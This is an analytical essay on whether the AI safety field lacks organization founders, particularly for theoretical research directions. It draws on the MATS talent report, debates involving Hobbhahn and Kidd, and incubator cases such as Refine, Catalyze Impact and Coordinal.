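In early 2024 MATS, a training programme, interviewed 31 senior people in AI safety, mostly about whom they wanted to hire. The resulting report, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), describes three types of researcher. Connectors have original ideas that link theory to experiments. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Amplifiers can do research but are best at managing people and projects.

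Most small organizations had formed around one Connector who wanted a team to pursue their ideas. In organizations with fewer than ten staff, the founders usually managed people themselves, and only at about 20 staff did organizations strongly need separate Amplifiers. A new organization therefore usually needs one founder who can both lead research and manage people, or two who can divide those jobs. Founders who can do both may be rare, since several interviewees thought that people with research vision tended to be less willing to compromise.

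A small direction is especially likely to lack someone who has their own research agenda and could also run an organization. Suppose 20 people work on a theory, five of them have their own agenda, and one researcher in ten could run an organization. If the two traits are unrelated, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five could do so. In a field of 500 people with the same proportions, about a dozen people would have both traits. A direction that starts small may therefore go years without organizations, even if its researchers are as entrepreneurial as those in other fields.

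A pair of founders can get around this. Resolution, for example, brought Irving together with people who had already built an organization. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd called recruiting Amplifiers the low-hanging fruit in field-building. But an Amplifier who wants to start a theory group must first find a theorist worth backing. Interviewees generally thought experts could reliably recognize a strong Connector only after weeks of conversation. A manager from outside the field can't do that alone, and would later have to take the theorist's word for whether the research was going well.

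The interviews suggest that organizations had little demand for new Connectors, while many inexperienced Connectors were applying to training programmes. One commenter objected that asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The report's authors replied that they had deliberately said little about what new organizations would need. The low demand therefore doesn't show that there were enough people who could lead their own agenda.

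### Theorists who may not want an organization

Founders doing experimental research have a strong reason to hire, because a good experimental agenda can keep dozens of people busy. In the discussion of the MATS report, one of its authors said that many interviewees wanted something like 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

A theorist may have much less work to hand out than an experimenter. If a mathematician spends 40 hours a week on a problem and running a group of five would take up 25, the group has to contribute more than she would have achieved in that time. An experimenter with a backlog of planned experiments could expect a new group to do so within weeks, but a theorist's new colleagues might need a year of study before they could help. A theorist also needs little equipment, so a grant for her own salary covers most of her costs.

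A theorist can also avoid much of the administration. *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety projects, lists several fiscal sponsors. One of them, Beacon, offers researchers "bureaucracy shielding" as well as administrative help. With a sponsor, she can accept grants and perhaps pay a colleague without setting up a board or a payroll.

Some researchers may have chosen to work without an organization. The former MIRI team had no agreed leadership structure, and most of its members applied for grants separately. If they preferred to work separately, the lack of a new institute is poor evidence that founders were scarce. Their choice may still have been bad for the research direction, because a lone researcher has nowhere to train newcomers and the work can stop when one person's grant ends.

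### Hobbhahn's case for more organizations

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn argued for new organizations on the grounds that existing ones turned away many able people. He thought the field would lose little even if more than half of the new organizations closed, because many of their staff would not otherwise have worked on AI safety, and they could apply elsewhere with more experience. Some people worried that new organizations would keep good researchers away from the safety teams at AI companies. Hobbhahn replied that the companies offered more money, status and computing power, so they could hire those researchers if they wanted to.

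He also wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years, which he thought existing organizations could not manage alone. He estimated that 100 to 500 people worked full-time on alignment, compared with about 130,000 on the Manhattan Project and 400,000 on the Apollo programme. If alignment were as hard as those projects, the field would have to grow about a thousandfold. He called this part of his argument speculative. By McAleese's count, the technical side of the field only doubled between 2022 and 2025.

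Hobbhahn believed that many people were "lurking", meaning they would not start an organization but would quickly join one if somebody else took charge. If so, the lack of a few founders could keep many researchers out of work. He suggested that groups of two to five try working together for six months before committing.

Two people who replied to his essay wanted to be founders. One was an experienced machine learning engineer who had led a team and spent about 18 months on independent alignment research. The engineer later added that Hobbhahn's post had led to a good job. The other had worked on interpretability for four months and wanted to open a lab, but had applied to several incubators and investors without success and thought a co-founder would help. A lack of willing founders was evidently not the only obstacle, though two comments are too little evidence to judge how good either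 founder would have been.

Hobbhahn also named two fairly junior researchers whose work he would have funded with at least $500,000 for a year. Their work became the basis of Timaeus and Cadenza Labs. This supports his claim that a founder doesn't need a long career first. But he picked them because their ideas already stood out, so these cases are weak evidence of what an average applicant could do.

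His argument is weaker for theory than for experiments. Many of the people he had in mind were engineers who could contribute within months if someone gave them a project, and a theory group would have few projects for them.

### Kidd's case, and the main reply

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd reports that applications from would-be MATS mentors were growing by 50% a year, while the number of researchers employed in the field was growing by only 25%. At 25% a year, the field would be about six times larger after eight years. Kidd would like it to be 10 to 100 times larger, which would require growth of 33% to 78% a year over the same period.

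Kidd blames a culture that came largely from academics, in which people admire individual insight more than the ability to build institutions. Podcasts and career advisers feature researchers, and grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organizations. Open Philanthropy said in 2023 that it set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person's training. Kidd also thinks that the people most worried about AI tend to be cautious and drawn to theory, while founders need to tolerate risk. If he is right, the theoretical directions would have had the fewest people suited to founding organizations.

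Kidd and Hobbhahn were both founders, as they acknowledged, and Kidd's job is also to expand the field.

Kidd observes that many of the field's successful founders, including Hobbhahn and METR's Beth Barnes, also work in research-heavy roles. He takes this as a sign that the field gives researchers more status. It could also mean that a safety research organization does better when its founder understands the research.

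The most detailed reply to Kidd made much the same point. The commenter, who had long experience evaluating grant applications, agreed that more people should start organizations but thought Kidd's reasons were weak. A start-up with a bad product loses its customers, but a safety organization can keep its donors for years while doing useless or even harmful work. The commenter argued that its leaders therefore need their own understanding of what makes AI dangerous, which they should develop and demonstrate by writing publicly or working for a long time with someone who has it. The commenter thought that young people encouraged to start something "in AI safety" would by default end up selling training environments to AI companies.

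The commenter also thought that growth could do harm. Kidd had proposed keeping standards high by filtering applicants. The commenter expected rejected applicants to resent this and push for lower standards, as people do at elite universities, and expected some to learn to look better than they were. The commenter also expected more safety researchers to take jobs at AI companies, and thought that safety researchers there had pressured others to understate the danger.

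Kidd answered that founders should test their ideas thoroughly but don't need to publish original research, though he agreed that founders of research organizations often should lead papers. He said he had felt little pressure from rejected applicants. MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and by its measures participants' technical skills had improved. The commenter replied that one would expect the acceptance rate to fall if more people were trying to game the selection, and thought recent participants understood AI risks less well than early ones.

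Kidd knew of only two start-ups from AI safety circles that sold training environments or data, compared with about 150 organizations that promoted safety. The commenter expected many more to follow, because the business had only recently become profitable, and offered to bet on it. Kidd's comparison is reassuring only if most of the 150 actually make AI safer, which the commenter doubted.

The two disagree less about theory than about the field as a whole, since both think the head of a research organization should usually understand and lead research. That makes it harder to solve a shortage of founders in agent foundations or debate by recruiting successful business people. Kidd's example of good support for founders is Halcyon Futures. He names seven organizations it helped launch, including Goodfire and Transluce, and none of them is a theory group.

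### Refine

One incubator, Refine, tried to produce people with new theoretical agendas. Conjecture, an AI company with offices in London, ran it from August to October 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Refine's director, Adam Shimi, complains in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) that newcomers usually learn from a researcher with an established agenda and absorb its assumptions. Shimi therefore mentored the participants himself, as a generalist who would criticize any idea without steering them towards one of his own.

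Five participants received a stipend, travel and housing. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on what makes alignment difficult to study. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, discussed the assumptions and flaws with Shimi, and either developed each idea or wrote up why they were dropping it. Kosoy and Wentworth were among five established researchers who promised to assess at least some of the results.

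Shimi wanted researchers with agendas radically different from existing ones. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* reports that none of the five participants met that standard. Two were pursuing their own research, but their approaches were fairly familiar. One was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before working on alignment. Together they had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme.

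Shimi thought he should have recruited more widely, since he had advertised mainly to people already close to AI safety and was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. He also wanted stricter selection and more structured teaching. But he planned no second cohort, because running one properly would have taken much more work, MATS was already training conceptual researchers, and he thought his own research at Conjecture was more neglected. He had also come to doubt the goal, because training other people to find new approaches postponed the question of what would solve alignment.

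One observer thought Shimi had judged Refine too harshly. The observer argued that even a very well-run programme would rarely produce a completely new direction, and that its most common success would be a variation on an existing approach. The observer agreed that three months was too short, but warned that a longer programme would need an exceptionally good leader to avoid holding participants back.

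The numbers support this milder view. Even if each participant had a 20% chance of developing a radically new agenda, which would be remarkably high, five participants would produce none about a third of the time. One participant, Tamsin Leake, founded Orthogonal the following year. Orthogonal is the only new agent foundations organization in McAleese's table. A programme whose organizers called it a failure may therefore have helped produce one of the few new organizations in the five directions, though Leake might have founded it anyway.

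### Catalyze Impact and later incubators

Catalyze Impact, a non-profit incubator, tried to bring the two kinds of founder together. Its *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator* proposed a three-month pilot for up to 20 people in the first half of 2024. Catalyze would introduce researchers and engineers to entrepreneurs and generalists, and help the resulting teams find mentors and money. The programme ran in London the following winter, and Catalyze lists the eleven organizations that took part.

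| Aim | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Controlling AI systems that may work against their users | Wiser Human, Luthien |
| Automating safety research | Lyra Research, one unnamed company |
| Testing AI agents that run for days or weeks | Anchor Research |
| Securing AI hardware against tampering | TamperSec |
| Emulating whole brains | Netholabs |
| Protecting people who report wrongdoing at AI companies | More Light |
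| Helping employees of AI companies improve safety | AI Leadership Collective |
| Theories and tools that adapt to their context | Live Theory |
| Cooperation modelled on animals and people | Aintelope |

None of the eleven fits squarely into one of the five directions. Live Theory comes closest to agent foundations. Its founder thinks that concepts such as deception are hard to give a fixed definition, and wants to use AI to produce theories that adjust to each situation. Aintelope simulates agents with mechanisms such as fear and maternal bonding to see whether they behave more safely, which overlaps somewhat with value learning and multi-agent safety. Even if both count, that is two of eleven organizations (18%), about the same share as the five out of 30 (17%) on the best reading of McAleese's table.

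Seven of the eleven organizations listed only one founder, even though a central purpose of the programme was to help people find co-founders. This suggests that introducing people is easier than forming lasting partnerships. Catalyze doesn't say how many theorists applied, so its list doesn't show whether few theorists wanted to start organizations or Catalyze preferred other applicants.

In autumn 2025, Catalyze Impact advertised in *Catalyze is hiring* for one person to run and expand its programmes and another to find exceptional founders. A reader of its earlier announcement, *AI Safety Research Organization Incubation Program*, had warned that founding many safety organizations would not necessarily make the world handle AI well, even though a world that did so would probably have many more of them.

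Most other incubators looked elsewhere for their founders. Seldon Lab runs a 12-week programme for young companies in safety and assurance technology, and Talos Network is testing one for European AI policy organizations. The closest successor to Refine was at PIBBSS, which runs research fellowships for people from fields such as biology and the social sciences. In *PIBBSS is hiring in a variety of roles*, Ammann (2024) sought staff for an incubation programme for new research agendas. A theorist needs an agenda before a manager can build an organization around it.

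Ordinary research training also produces founders. MATS's job advertisement *Recruiting Lead* says that 10% of the programme's alumni have co-founded organizations. Apollo Research and Cadenza Labs both have roots in the programme. But founders usually build on what they have learned, and as MATS moved towards experimental research, its future founders probably became less likely to start theory groups.

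### Coordinal

Two members of Catalyze's cohort had separately planned to automate safety research, and they founded Coordinal together. Coefficient Giving later declined to fund the start-up's $1 million budget. When Coordinal closed in 2026, one founder published an unusually frank account of what had gone wrong.

One founder thinks funding shapes what people build. Charitable funders prefer founders with research credentials and projects that experts already agree are valuable, while investors prefer products that customers will buy. Work that is neither recognized research nor a product can fail to attract funding from either group. The founder believes the field most needs work of this kind.

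The founder also had problems besides funding. In little more than a year, the founder parted from a partner at Catalyze and then from two co-founders at Coordinal. The founder came to see the advice to find a co-founder as partly a way to reassure funders. Without enough staff, the founder tried to be a manager, a research engineer and a cloud engineer at once. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, made some of the early software redundant, and a friend who tried the finished app could not work out how to use it.

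After about a month and $30,000 of computing, Coordinal's system had roughly tripled its average score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. By then, newer models could match its results. The founder regretted not producing such results six to ten months earlier, when they might have persuaded funders, and also regretted refusing to estimate how much the project would reduce the risk from AI.

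A single account like this can show that a proposed cause is possible, but not how common it is. Even in this case the cause is uncertain, because a funder might have rejected an excellent idea for being unfamiliar, or might have noticed that AI companies would soon build the same tools. The founder's own list of mistakes makes the second explanation quite plausible.

Coordinal also needed far more computing and engineering than a theory group would. A theorist with good publications might meet the standard for research credentials that Coordinal did not meet, but an unfamiliar agenda would still be a disadvantage. Coordinal's founder concluded that it might have been better to take independent funding without starting an organization, as several agent foundations researchers did.

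### The missing data

The 2026 review found no systematic data on a shortage of founders. The reviewer guessed that a few tens of new organizations open each year, and knew of no incubator that had reported a lack of promising founders. The reviewer suspected that the field could use more founders, but thought it might already have enough and lack the means to support them.

The review suggests that founders could be missing partly because incubators and funders want them to have credibility, which people in AI safety mostly gain through research jobs and fellowships. A good organizer with no research background may therefore never get the chance to work with a theorist. A survey of existing founders would miss such people because it would include only those who had enough credibility.

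The reviewer had worked in AI safety for only four months and relied heavily on material from Kidd and MATS, so the review is not independent support for Kidd's argument. Newer interviews wouldn't settle the matter either, because MATS describes its 2026 follow-up on hiring needs as a synthesis of impressions and not a quantitative study.

Incubators could supply some of the missing evidence by publishing the research directions of all their applicants. If 40 theorists applied to Catalyze and it accepted one, the selection process would deserve a closer look. If only one applied, better incubators would not help much until more theorists wanted to start organizations.
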